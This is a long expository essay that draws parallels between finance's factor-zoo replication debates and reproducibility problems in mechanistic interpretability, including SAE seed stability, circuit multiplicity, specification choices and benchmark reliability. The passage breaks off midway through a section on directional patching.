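Testing factors one at a time identified 21 as redundant, testing them in pairs added 87, and testing larger groups added 18, for a total of 126. A second benchmark, which shared only the market factor with the first, gave 122 redundant factors, 116 of which were also redundant under the first. 132 factors were redundant under at least one benchmark. The 21 that were redundant under neither include measures of cash profits, research spending and accruals (the gap between reported earnings and cash).

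Jensen and colleagues found that 82% of American factors replicate, yet 132 of the 153 factors (86%) appear redundant. Both can be true because Jensen and colleagues measured alpha against the market alone. A second version of momentum beats the market for the same reason as the first, and adds little to it. Chib and colleagues call the 132 factors "fake" and link them to a replication crisis, but a factor can be real even if it duplicates another.

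The figure of 132 may also be too high. After the first round, 132 candidates remained, forming 8,646 pairs. Each candidate belonged to 131 of them and needed only one accepted pair to count as redundant. The 20% limit applies to pairs, so the share of mistakes among factors could be larger. The method also treats the members of a pair as both redundant or both independent, so an independent factor could be counted as redundant because its partner clearly is.

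In *The Hidden Structure of the Factor Zoo*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to compress the same 153 factors instead of eliminating them one by one. Their model combines the characteristics, and their interactions with four economic indicators, into eight synthetic factors that it uses to predict returns. A strategy based on these predictions had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.38 between 1987 and 2023, and 1.43 with only the first three synthetic factors. This small improvement means little, because they chose three after seeing that performance peaked there.

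None of the three synthetic factors draws mainly on just one of Jensen and colleagues' 13 themes. Three factors can therefore summarise the zoo even though their information comes from many of the original characteristics.

### Regressing a latent on other latents

None of these papers discusses neural networks, but a researcher can regress a new latent's activations on those of known latents and on the words of the text. The intercept doesn't matter here, because it is a level of activation rather than a return. The researcher instead checks whether the residual, the part of the new latent's activity that the known ones don't predict, still tracks the concept. The researcher can also run the regression on effects, by measuring how much ablating each latent changes the network's output on each text and checking whether the known latents' effects account for the new one's.

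Suppose a new latent has a correlation of 0.30 with medical text, a known latent has a correlation of 0.40, and the two latents have a correlation of 0.70 with each other. Once the researcher accounts for the known latent, the new one's correlation falls to

$$\frac{0.30 - 0.70 \times 0.40}{\sqrt{(1-0.70^2)(1-0.40^2)}} \approx 0.03.$$

As in any screen with plentiful text, the researcher should judge this remainder by its size rather than its statistical significance. In a large dictionary, a researcher using double selection would control for the latents that predict the concept and those that predict the new latent.

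Two properties of SAEs complicate this test. The first is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that a small dictionary had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three. One fired mainly on the letters, another on the digits, and the third on base64 that encoded ordinary text. Each of the three adds something to the other two, but counting them as three discoveries would overstate how much was found.

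In feature absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. Suppose one latent fires on words that start with L and another fires on "lion". The sparsity penalty is lower when one latent fires than when both do, so the "lion" latent can absorb the information about the first letter, and the L latent then doesn't fire on that word. Because the two latents rarely fire together, a regression on activations will miss their overlap, though their directions may still reveal it. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, advise checking what share of the true cases a latent fires on, which would reveal that the L latent misses "lion".

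### Retraining with another seed

An SAE starts training from random weights set by a number called the seed. If the dictionary depended only on the network being studied, changing the seed should just reorder the latents.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this with pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents of the two SAEs one-to-one to maximize average similarity, once using the encoder weights and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

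*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) paired latents by their decoder directions and reported the average cosine with no cut-off. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) trained 96 SAEs and counted how often each latent had any counterpart in the other SAEs with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7. The table gives results for TopK SAEs.

| Study | Network | Latents | Result |
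|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% of latents shared by two SAEs |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% of latents shared by two SAEs |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M | 16,384 | Average cosine of 0.80 |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2 | 16,384 | Average latent reappears in 75% of other SAEs |

The 0.80 is an average across latents, not the share that recurred. It could come from 70% of latents with near-perfect partners, averaging 0.97, and 30% with poor ones, averaging 0.40. Song and colleagues also picked the training settings that gave the highest agreement, so their figure shows what is achievable rather than typical. Paulo and Belrose's shares are lower partly because their dictionaries were larger, and they found that larger dictionaries overlap less. Even with nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one appeared in none of the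 other eight.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the rest fell in between. Training for ten times as long lowered the unstable share only to about 8%.

Stable latents fired more than twice as often as unstable ones, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Labels for unstable latents used the word "substring" more often than labels for stable ones (39% compared with 11%) and "phrase" less often (4% compared with 32%). Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the network's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Song and colleagues found a similar pattern for frequency, with an average cosine of 0.51 for the rarest latents and 0.96 for the most common.

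The studies' results differ for the older ReLU design, which uses a sparsity penalty. Song and colleagues found it less consistent than TopK, partly because it had more latents that hardly ever fired. The other two teams found it more consistent. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, with about 60 latents active at a time, only 0.3% of ReLU latents were unstable, but the ReLU SAE explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. A more reproducible SAE can therefore describe the network less accurately.

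Retraining also distinguishes trained networks from random ones more clearly than label scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still receive high-scoring labels. A stable latent can still have the wrong label. Every run uses the same network and the same kind of text, so a latent that responds to "Let's break down" could recur in every run without representing reasoning.

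A latent can still be meaningful even if it changes with the random seed. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 160 latents on artificial data that had only 80 true features. The SAEs recovered the true features with an average cosine of 0.95, but two runs agreed with each other at only 0.77. Because the SAEs had more latents than they needed, each run represented the same features in a different way.

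### Different vectors in the same space

Two sets of factors can contain different vectors and still explain the same returns. For example, an economist could replace the value and profitability factors with their sum and their difference, which have different average returns from the originals. Any mixture of the old pair is also a mixture of the new pair, so a spanning regression of a third factor on either pair gives exactly the same alpha.

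The same holds for an SAE's reconstruction. If the columns of $D$ are the directions of a group of latents and $z$ holds their activations, then for any invertible matrix $R$

$$Dz = (DR)(R^{-1}z).$$

The new directions, $DR$, reconstruct everything the old ones did. In a four-dimensional space, for example, one run might learn four perpendicular directions, and another might learn four that each have a cosine of 0.5 or −0.5 with every one of the first four. Both sets would span the whole space, but no direction in one set would have a match at 0.7 in the other.

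Sparsity usually determines the choice, because most rotations would require more latents to be active at once. It does so less reliably when many features share a few dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

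In GPT-2, the unstable latents were also less spread out than the stable ones. By one measure, their dimensionality was 59% to 65% of the full space's, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main directions among one run's unstable latents described the unstable latents in other runs well. This suggests many unstable latents are alternative descriptions of the same region, though Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that all are.

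However, the region is large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture, on average, 60% of any vector's squared length. We therefore learn much less about the network from finding that such a large subspace persists than we would from finding a persistent plane.

### Many circuits for one computation

Circuits can vary in the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated tokens, then "A B C", and must continue with "D". They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, using fresh tokens each time, and obtained 75 circuits. Their automated search method deletes connections whose removal barely changes the output.

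Circuits for rare tokens were larger in four of the five models, but circuits from the same band overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, two circuits shared on average 38.5% of their combined connections if they came from the same band and 36.6% if they did not. Most of the apparent specialisation was therefore no greater than the variation between repeated searches.

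To see whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections found in all five conditions and added those found in only one. The added connections improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own. In the four larger models, connections found in at least three conditions were enough to match the full circuits almost exactly. The researchers found the same broad transfer in a second task, subject-verb agreement.

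This test can detect real specialisation. Makou and colleagues trained small networks to either copy an answer from the prompt or recall it from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six of these networks, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components. In those six, circuits for different rules overlapped by 21%, compared with 79% for repeated searches under the same rule, and connections specific to one rule did not help with the other.

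The circuits for rare and common tokens were not fully interchangeable, though, as the added connections helped their own band more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy. This advantage disappeared when Makou and colleagues replaced ablated activations with zeros, but that left the larger models close to chance, with little room for a difference to appear. In the largest model, circuits for rare tokens scored 92% on common ones, while circuits for common tokens scored 72% on rare ones. Makou and colleagues attribute this gap to the larger size of the rare-token circuits.

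A looser evaluation would have hidden much of this. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Doing so raised the accuracy of the connections common to all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### A latent, a cluster or a subspace

Someone who only wants to flag medical messages can use one SAE and ignore those trained with other seeds, but a claim about what the network itself represents should not depend on the seed.

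A claim about a single latent is reasonable if close matches appear in most retrained SAEs and the latent adds something beyond the latents already known. If splitting or absorption has divided a concept among several latents, it is better to judge them as a cluster, much as Jensen and colleagues judged related factors together. For words that start with L, the cluster would include the general latent and specific ones, such as the latent for "lion", and we would test whether at least one of them fires on each such word.

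If the individual directions change between seeds but still span the same subspace, the claim should be about the subspace. A researcher could find the subspace with each of two seeds and test whether probes restricted to each one detect the concept equally well. Both should outperform probes restricted to random subspaces of the same dimension. Similarly, a claim about a circuit should include only the connections that recur in most repeated searches, and treat the rest as one of several possible routes.

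Larger units are easier to reproduce but less informative. The full activation space is the same for every seed, so saying that a concept is represented somewhere in it is uninformative. The most informative claim is about the smallest unit that reappears after retraining. Finding a concept in the same five of GPT-2's 768 dimensions each time narrows down where the network represents it, while finding that it takes 470 dimensions rules out very little.

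## How far the result depends on the analyst's choices

An analyst has to choose more than the random seed. A researcher testing a factor must decide which stocks to include, where to divide the ranked stocks into groups and how to weight the portfolios. A researcher looking for a circuit must choose the prompts, the ablation method and a cut-off for how many connections to keep. A specification is a complete set of such choices. Two careful researchers can have good reasons to choose different specifications, and can get different answers from the same data.

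### The weight of tiny companies

In *Replicating Anomalies*, Hou, Xue and Zhang (2020) retested 452 anomalies, and 65% failed to reach a t-statistic of 1.96. Jensen and colleagues took the resulting 35% replication rate as their starting point. The result depends heavily on how Hou and colleagues treated microcaps, which are stocks small enough to rank in the smallest fifth of companies on the New York Stock Exchange. Their treatment matters because microcaps make up about 60% of American stocks but only 3% of the market's total value (Hou, Xue and Zhang, 2017, an earlier version of the paper).

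Suppose a characteristic earns 1% a month among microcaps and 0.1% among all other stocks, and a portfolio holds both kinds in the same proportions as the market. If the portfolio weights stocks equally, microcaps make up 60% of it, and it returns 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 0.1%, or 0.64% a month. If it weights them by company size, microcaps make up only 3%, and it returns 0.03 × 1% + 0.97 × 0.1%, or about 0.13%.

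The cut-offs matter too. Microcaps tend to have the most extreme characteristics, so they crowd into the top and bottom tenths of a ranking of all stocks. Hou and colleagues took their cut-offs from NYSE stocks alone, which lets more large companies into both portfolios. The table gives the share of anomalies that fail under each approach. The figures come from the paper, from a passage that Chen and Zimmermann quote, and from a summary by LeCompte, in *Most Stock Anomalies Fake News?*

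| Specification | Years the original papers studied | Data extended to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| NYSE cut-offs, weights by company size | 65% | 65% |
| Cut-offs from all stocks, equal weights | 43% | 52% |

Raising the threshold to 2.78 to allow for multiple testing increases the top right figure to 82%. The same team could therefore report a failure rate anywhere from 43% to 82% for the same anomalies.

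Both ways of weighting are defensible. Weighting companies equally shows how a typical company's shares perform, while weighting them by size shows how a typical invested dollar performs. Hou and colleagues prefer weighting by size because microcaps are so expensive to trade that investors could not collect much of the apparent return.

Chen and Zimmermann got a third answer by trying to reproduce the original papers' results with similar methods. Of the 240 characteristics behind the 452 anomalies, they counted only 118 that the original papers had clearly shown to predict returns. In their reconstruction, 117 of these passed and the other had a t-statistic of 1.93, so the failure rate was below 1%. They also found that weighting by size, or leaving out the smallest stocks, lowered average returns by about 30%, so a reproducible result can still depend on microcaps.

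The freedom to choose also makes estimates of how many factors are false less reliable. If a researcher tries five independent specifications of a worthless factor and reports the best, the chance that it passes a 5% test rises to $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Real specifications overlap, so the increase is usually smaller, but readers can't tell how many specifications the researcher tried. Systematically Biased's *Pockets of Replicability (Post#5)* summarises an argument by López de Prado and Fabozzi that, for this reason, one cannot infer the share of false factors from published t-statistics alone.

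### 164 teams and one dataset

In *Nonstandard Errors* (2024), Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues measured how much analysts' choices affect a result when nobody is trying to get a significant one. They gave 164 research teams the same six hypotheses and the same 720 million records of trades in futures on a European share index from 2002 to 2018. Each hypothesis concerned a trend, for which each team reported an average yearly change and its standard error. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so the teams had no reason to search for a low p-value.

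An ordinary standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the same team repeated its analysis on new samples. Menkveld and colleagues call the variation between teams on one sample the nonstandard error. They measure it as the interquartile range, which is the width of the middle half of the estimates:

$$\text{NSE} = Q_{0.75} - Q_{0.25}.$$

The spread in the teams' estimates, measured as the width of the middle half, would be zero if every team used the same method. "Nonstandard Errors" compares this spread with the median standard error multiplied by 1.35, because the middle half of a bell curve is about 1.35 standard deviations wide. The paper reports this comparison for market efficiency, and the last column of the table extends it to the other five hypotheses.

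| Yearly change in | Median estimate (%) | Nonstandard error (points) | Width implied by the standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market efficiency | −1.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Trading cost (realised bid-ask spread) | 0.0 | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Clients' share of trading volume | −3.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Trading cost on clients' orders | 0.1 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Share of clients' orders placed at the market price | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
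| Clients' trading revenue | 0.0 | 21.4 | 13.1 |

Teams' estimates of the change in market efficiency were spread twice as widely as the standard error implied. A quarter of the teams found efficiency falling by more than 6.2% a year, and another quarter found it rising by more than 0.5%. Teams agreed much better on the clients' share of volume, where the data label every trade as a client's or the exchange member's own, so analysts had fewer choices to make.

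The teams disagreed about efficiency partly because they used different time scales. A market is efficient in this sense if its prices follow a random walk, in which the variance of price changes grows in proportion to the interval, so ten-minute changes should have ten times the variance of one-minute changes. Some teams compared seconds with minutes, and others compared days with months. Teams that used short intervals tended to find that efficiency had declined, while some that used long ones found that it had improved.

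Results also depended on how teams averaged changes. Suppose a measure rises from 100 to 200 and then returns to 100. The two changes are +100% and −50%, which average +25% although the measure ended where it started. The average change in its logarithm is zero. Menkveld and colleagues found that the choice between percentage and logarithmic changes could make a large difference when a team turned daily changes into a yearly trend.

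The teams then received comments from two anonymous reviewers, read the five highest-rated papers, and could revise their estimates. The nonstandard error fell by 47% over the whole process. Papers that reviewers rated more highly differed less from one another even before the revisions. The teams' academic credentials made little difference to the spread of the middle half of the estimates. The convergence is encouraging but doesn't show that the final answers were more accurate, since teams that copied the same well-regarded paper would agree even if it was wrong. Most teams had also underestimated how much their results would differ.

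### 7,561 specifications for one behaviour

Researchers can also run many specifications themselves instead of recruiting many teams. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, applied it to circuits in GPT-2 small, using the task in which the model should continue a sentence with "Mary" instead of "John". Each circuit was a subset of the network's 32,491 connections, or edges.

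Mahale identified seven kinds of choice, took every option from published work, and registered the plan before the main run.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Objective used to find important edges | 7, of which one did not run |
| What replaces an ablated activation | 7 |
| How to corrupt the prompt for comparison | 4 |
| Measure of whether the circuit works | 4 |
| Threshold for choosing the circuit's size | 3 |
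| Version of the prompt | 2 |
| Random seed, which selects the prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ablation methods don't use a corrupted prompt, so the choices of ablation method and corrupted prompt combine in 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 ways. With the six objectives that ran, there are 6 × 22 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 5 = 15,840 specifications in total. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold and 8,279 did not.

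A fixed program then converted each circuit into a short claim, of the kind a company might file under the European Union's AI Act, which requires documentation of how high-risk systems work. The main version of the claim describes the circuit as lying mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and as sparse, moderate or distributed. The specifications produced nine different claims. The most common, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of specifications, and the next, "late layers, sparse", from 28.5%.

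Mahale's flip rate is the probability that two specifications drawn at random give different claims. If $n_c$ of the $N$ specifications give claim $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

Suppose that, of ten specifications, five place a circuit in the early layers, three in the late layers and two in the middle layers. Of the 45 possible pairs of specifications, 10 agree on early, 3 on late and 1 on middle. The other 31 pairs disagree, so the flip rate is 31/45, or 69%. If nine specifications had placed the circuit in the early layers and one in the late layers, 36 pairs would agree and the flip rate would be 20%.

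The flip rate for GPT-2 small was 73.2%. The highest possible rate with nine claims is about 89%, which occurs when all nine are equally common.

Mahale also proposes a rule for when a company may file such a claim. The share of specifications that support the most common claim must be at least $1-\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the disagreement a regulator will tolerate. The invented case with nine votes out of ten passes at a tolerance of 10%. The real share of 41.1% fails at all three tolerances Mahale registered, even the loosest, 20%. Simpler claims failed as well. A version with only two possible statements had a flip rate of 39.5%, and the more common statement came from 72.9% of specifications.

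Holding any one choice constant still left the flip rate high. Using the same measure of whether a circuit works lowered it to 59.4%, but holding any of the other six choices constant left it above 70%. The random seed made almost no difference.

### Circuits of different sizes

The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and much of the disagreement comes from comparing circuits of different sizes. Without adjusting for size, discovered circuits had a higher flip rate (73.2%) than random ones (67.7%). When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the rate for discovered circuits fell to about 27%, compared with 42% for random circuits of the same sizes, so the search methods do find something about the network.

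Differences in size also explain much of the low overlap between circuits. Mahale measures overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The median pair overlaps by 4%. But a circuit of 10 edges that lies entirely inside one of 1,000 edges overlaps with it by 1%. The sizes in the paper imply that about 47% of pairs could not have overlapped by more than 4%, even if the smaller circuit had been entirely inside the larger. The median is therefore weak evidence of whether the circuits contradict one another.

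Even the 27% figure is an average over very different cases. At 5,000 edges and above, every specification led to the same claim, but so did every random circuit, because a circuit that large touches nearly every component. For circuits of 2,000 edges or fewer, flip rates ranged from 34% to 58%. A third of the circuits had only 10 edges, and circuits this small got the right answer about 51% of the time on average, roughly the same as guessing between two names. Few researchers would publish a circuit that performed so badly, so disagreement among these circuits is weak evidence that published explanations would disagree.

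Mahale checked whether the circuits were different routes to the same behaviour, as Makou and colleagues found for circuits discovered with different inputs. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of examples. But Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected from their accuracies alone, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It stayed below 0.05 at every size, including the largest, where the circuits were right about 95% of the time. The circuits were therefore not interchangeable, although at the largest sizes they made too few errors to provide much evidence.

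The 73.2% figure applies to Mahale's set of specifications, and two real analysts might disagree more or less often. Each of Menkveld's teams submitted the analysis it thought best, whereas Mahale gave equal weight to every combination that produced a circuit, however few researchers would choose it. The threshold also removed some combinations far more often than others, so one of the four measures of whether a circuit works accounts for 52% of the surviving specifications instead of an equal 25%. The study covers one small model and one task, and Mahale had registered a repeat on Pythia-160M but not yet run it.

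### Resampling the inputs

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, distinguish between changes in a circuit that might come from the sample of inputs and those that might come from the method. These correspond roughly to Menkveld's standard and nonstandard errors, though Méloux and colleagues don't draw that comparison.

They measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small on each input by patching one edge at a time. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was often about half its average. Exact measurement is too slow for most purposes, so circuit searches usually estimate the effects from gradients. With a common gradient-based estimate, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

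Méloux and colleagues tested how much whole circuits vary by using the bootstrap, which creates new datasets by drawing inputs from the original one with replacement. They searched for a circuit in each of 100 such datasets. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56, which means that circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. Rewording the prompts gave a higher index of 0.80. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average index under the bootstrap is above 0.8, or about 89% shared edges for circuits of equal size.

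Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one test of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the task was to complete a sentence with a later year than the one in the prompt. Two versions of the search found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about 20% of inputs, so this score did not favor either circuit. On the task with two names, the most different pair of circuits shared a single edge, but both differed from the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so that pair is better evidence that the searches failed than that the model has several good explanations.

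Méloux and colleagues warn that instability does not prove that several circuits are equally right, because some of it could come from noise. More inputs should reduce the instability that comes from sampling. But more inputs would not make two methods agree if the methods measure different things, just as more trades would not settle whether to compare seconds with minutes or days with months.

### Settings that reverse a benchmark

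Researchers also have to choose a score. Developers of SAEs usually compare designs on SAEBench, the set of benchmarks that Chanin audited. In one part of the audit, Chanin scored the same SAE five times, changing only the test's random seed. If the five scores have a standard deviation of $s$, two single scores must differ by about $3.93s$ to be significantly different at the 5% level.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
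|---|---|---|
| Identify a concept from five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy of latents' labels | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Identify a concept from one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Spurious Correlation Removal, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted Probe Perturbation, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Some published differences are about this small. On a similar test with one latent, Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary and the one with a random decoder differed by only 0.03, though averaging three runs reduced the noise.

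The last two tests have a more serious problem. Spurious Correlation Removal starts with a probe trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. It then removes the latents most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether that probe's performance drops more than the performance of probes for related concepts.

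Spurious Correlation Removal and Targeted Probe Perturbation both score an SAE by removing some of its latents, and the analyst chooses how many. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and compared their scores with how closely their directions matched the true feature directions. For Spurious Correlation Removal, the rank correlation was 0.65 with 10 latents removed, −0.15 with 100 and −0.64 with 500, so at 500 better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even with 10 removed, a perfect dictionary scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. For Targeted Probe Perturbation with 10 removed, the correlation was about zero. On a real network, both scores fell during training when the tests removed 500 latents.

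The remaining tests passed more of Chanin's checks but had trouble separating similar SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of one design with three seeds each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants beyond the noise, and four of those seven concern reconstruction alone. On nine others, the best variant was different for each seed, so a developer who trained each variant once would have picked one largely by luck. This may be partly because the variants were almost equally good, in which case no test could reliably rank them.

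The most reliable test used 113 datasets. An older version used only five, and Chanin suggests that adding datasets would improve other tests too.

### Which choices to fix

If every developer had agreed to remove 500 latents, their results would have been comparable, but often ranked in the wrong order. A standard procedure prevents researchers from picking the version that suits them, but the standard may still be wrong. One way to choose a standard is to test each setting on data where the answer is known, such as Chanin's artificial data, and adopt one that gets the answer right.

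Other choices change the question the researcher is asking. Economists who weight stocks equally and those who weight them by size both give correct answers, but to different questions. Similarly, a circuit search that swaps the names in a prompt makes a different comparison from one that adds random noise. Agreeing on one option would hide this difference, so the claim should state which option the researcher used.

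| Choice | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds and samples of inputs | Repeat with many and report the spread | No seed or sample is better than another |
| Weights in a portfolio | State them in the claim and show both versions | They answer different questions |
| Ablation method and corrupted prompt | State them in the claim and try several | Each makes a different comparison |
| Size of the circuit | Compare circuits of equal size | Otherwise a difference in size looks like a contradiction |
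| Number of latents a benchmark removes | Fix it after tests with known answers | A bad setting can reverse the ranking |

Under Mahale's rule for filing a claim, a company lists the defensible options and reports how many support its claim, which puts the second and third treatments into practice. But a company could satisfy the rule by listing only options that support its claim, so someone else should draw up the list, or the company should register it before seeing the results.

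A vague claim can also have high support. In Mahale's test, all the random circuits with 1,000 edges or more led to the same claim, so that claim would have had 100% support. Comparing a claim's support with its support among random circuits of the same size would expose this problem.

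## Testing by intervention and by practical use

Interpretability researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing a single activation and observing the effect on the output. They can't determine this from a label score or a probe's accuracy alone. Economists can't intervene in the same way, since they can't rerun the stock market without the value factor.

### What each intervention can establish

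Ablating a component tests whether a behaviour depends on it, while ablating everything outside a proposed circuit tests whether the circuit can produce the behaviour by itself.

Patching is more specific because it can show what information a component carries. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives an example in which a researcher stores one component's output on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and substitutes it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the model then predicts "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component matters for recalling where a landmark is.

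Steering tests whether a direction can influence the output. If strengthening a latent labeled "baseball" makes the model mention baseball in a poem about something else, that supports the label in a way that the passages where the latent fires cannot.

All three can mislead. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero or an average, which may be a value the component never produces on real text, so the model may fail for reasons unrelated to the behaviour. Ablation can also make an important component look useless. Thomas McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that when they removed one component of a language model, others that were normally inactive could take over its function. Steering shows what a direction does when strongly amplified, which may be more than it does on ordinary text.

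### Five tests for a circuit

Kevin Wang's team reported a score of 87% for its circuit in GPT-2 small, but readers had little to compare that figure with. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) introduced five tests that provide a comparison. The tests measure how well a circuit, defined as a set of edges, reproduces the full model's score on a task.

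| Test | Comparison | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit and the full model, input by input | Each outscores the other about half the time (40% to 60%) |
| Independence | The full model and the model without the circuit | Their scores are statistically unrelated |
| Minimality | Each edge of the circuit and edges from random paths added to it | No edge falls clearly short of mattering more than 90% of the random ones |
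| Sufficiency | The circuit and random circuits | It reproduces the model better than 90% of them |
| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit and removing a random circuit | Removing it does more damage in 90% of comparisons |

To test sufficiency and partial necessity, Shi and colleagues compared a circuit with 100 random circuits, built from random paths between the model's input and output. A circuit that truly beats slightly fewer than 90% of random circuits could still beat 90 of these 100 by luck, so it has to beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level.

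The tests covered six known circuits. Two belong to small transformers that a program called Tracr compiled from written instructions, so researchers know exactly which edges the computation uses. The induction circuit continues a repeated pattern, for example by predicting "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs". The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function. The greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The sixth circuit performs the task with two names.

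| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (toy model) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (toy model) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Two names (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The equivalence test is strict because it counts only which score is higher, so a circuit that is very slightly worse than the model on every input fails. The independence test has no tolerance, so with enough data even a trace of the behaviour left in the rest of the network would make the circuit fail. But a circuit passes both tests when the data show no significant difference or link, so a small sample makes passing easier. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real fault.

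The proposed circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. The two GPT-2 circuits reproduced the model significantly better than random circuits containing 90% of its edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random ones containing 30%. The share of random circuits that did well tended to be about the same as the share that happened to include the whole proposed circuit, as one would expect if the proposed edges were the ones that mattered.

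Researchers can also use the failures on minimality to improve a circuit. They could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about 20% of those in the circuit for two names, without making either circuit less faithful to the model.

Partial necessity was the least reliable test. All four discovered circuits passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the network, and all but the docstring circuit passed when they came from the whole model. But for the two GPT-2 circuits, Shi and colleagues found that patching activations from an altered prompt into the circuit alone did more damage than patching them into the entire model. This did not happen when they used zeros instead. Patching the entire model gives its answer to the altered prompt, whereas patching only part of it mixes activations from two prompts, which may itself cause damage.

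### Two pathways and three acceptable circuits

Even a perfectly measured ablation can leave several explanations standing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two internal components, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is

$$Y = A \text{ or } B,$$

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore outputs $X$ by two routes, each of which would be enough.

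Suppose a network has two interchangeable components, $A$ and $B$, and a researcher looks for a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The output is right every time, whether the researcher keeps $A$, $B$, or both. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out $\{A, B\}$, which is the full description of the network, and leaves a tie between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$ that no further preference for simplicity can break. Ablating one component at a time is even worse, because the output never changes and both components look irrelevant.

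Setting a component to a chosen value does separate the candidates. A circuit that leaves out $A$ predicts that changing $A$ has no effect.

| Description | Nothing set | $A$ set to 1 while $X = 0$ | $A$ set to 0 while $X = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | $X$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\{A\}$ | $X$ | 1 | 0 |
| $\{B\}$ | $X$ | 0 | 1 |
| $\{A, B\}$ | $X$ | 1 | 1 |

Only $\{A, B\}$ agrees with the network in every column. Which circuit the network contains is not identifiable from ablating everything outside the circuit, but it becomes identifiable once the researcher also sets $A$. Running the ablations on more inputs would not have helped. Adding interventions can only shorten the list of exact explanations.

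The example is easy because its designers knew where both routes were. In a large network, a backup route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will expose it. A researcher who has tested only by ablation should therefore claim only that a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, not that the network produces it that way.

### A direction that creates its own pathway

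Researchers often want to patch a direction instead of a whole component. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, and $x_A$ and $x_B$ are a component's activations on two inputs, patching from $A$ into $B$ along $v$ gives

$$x_B + (v \cdot x_A - v \cdot x_B)\,v.$$

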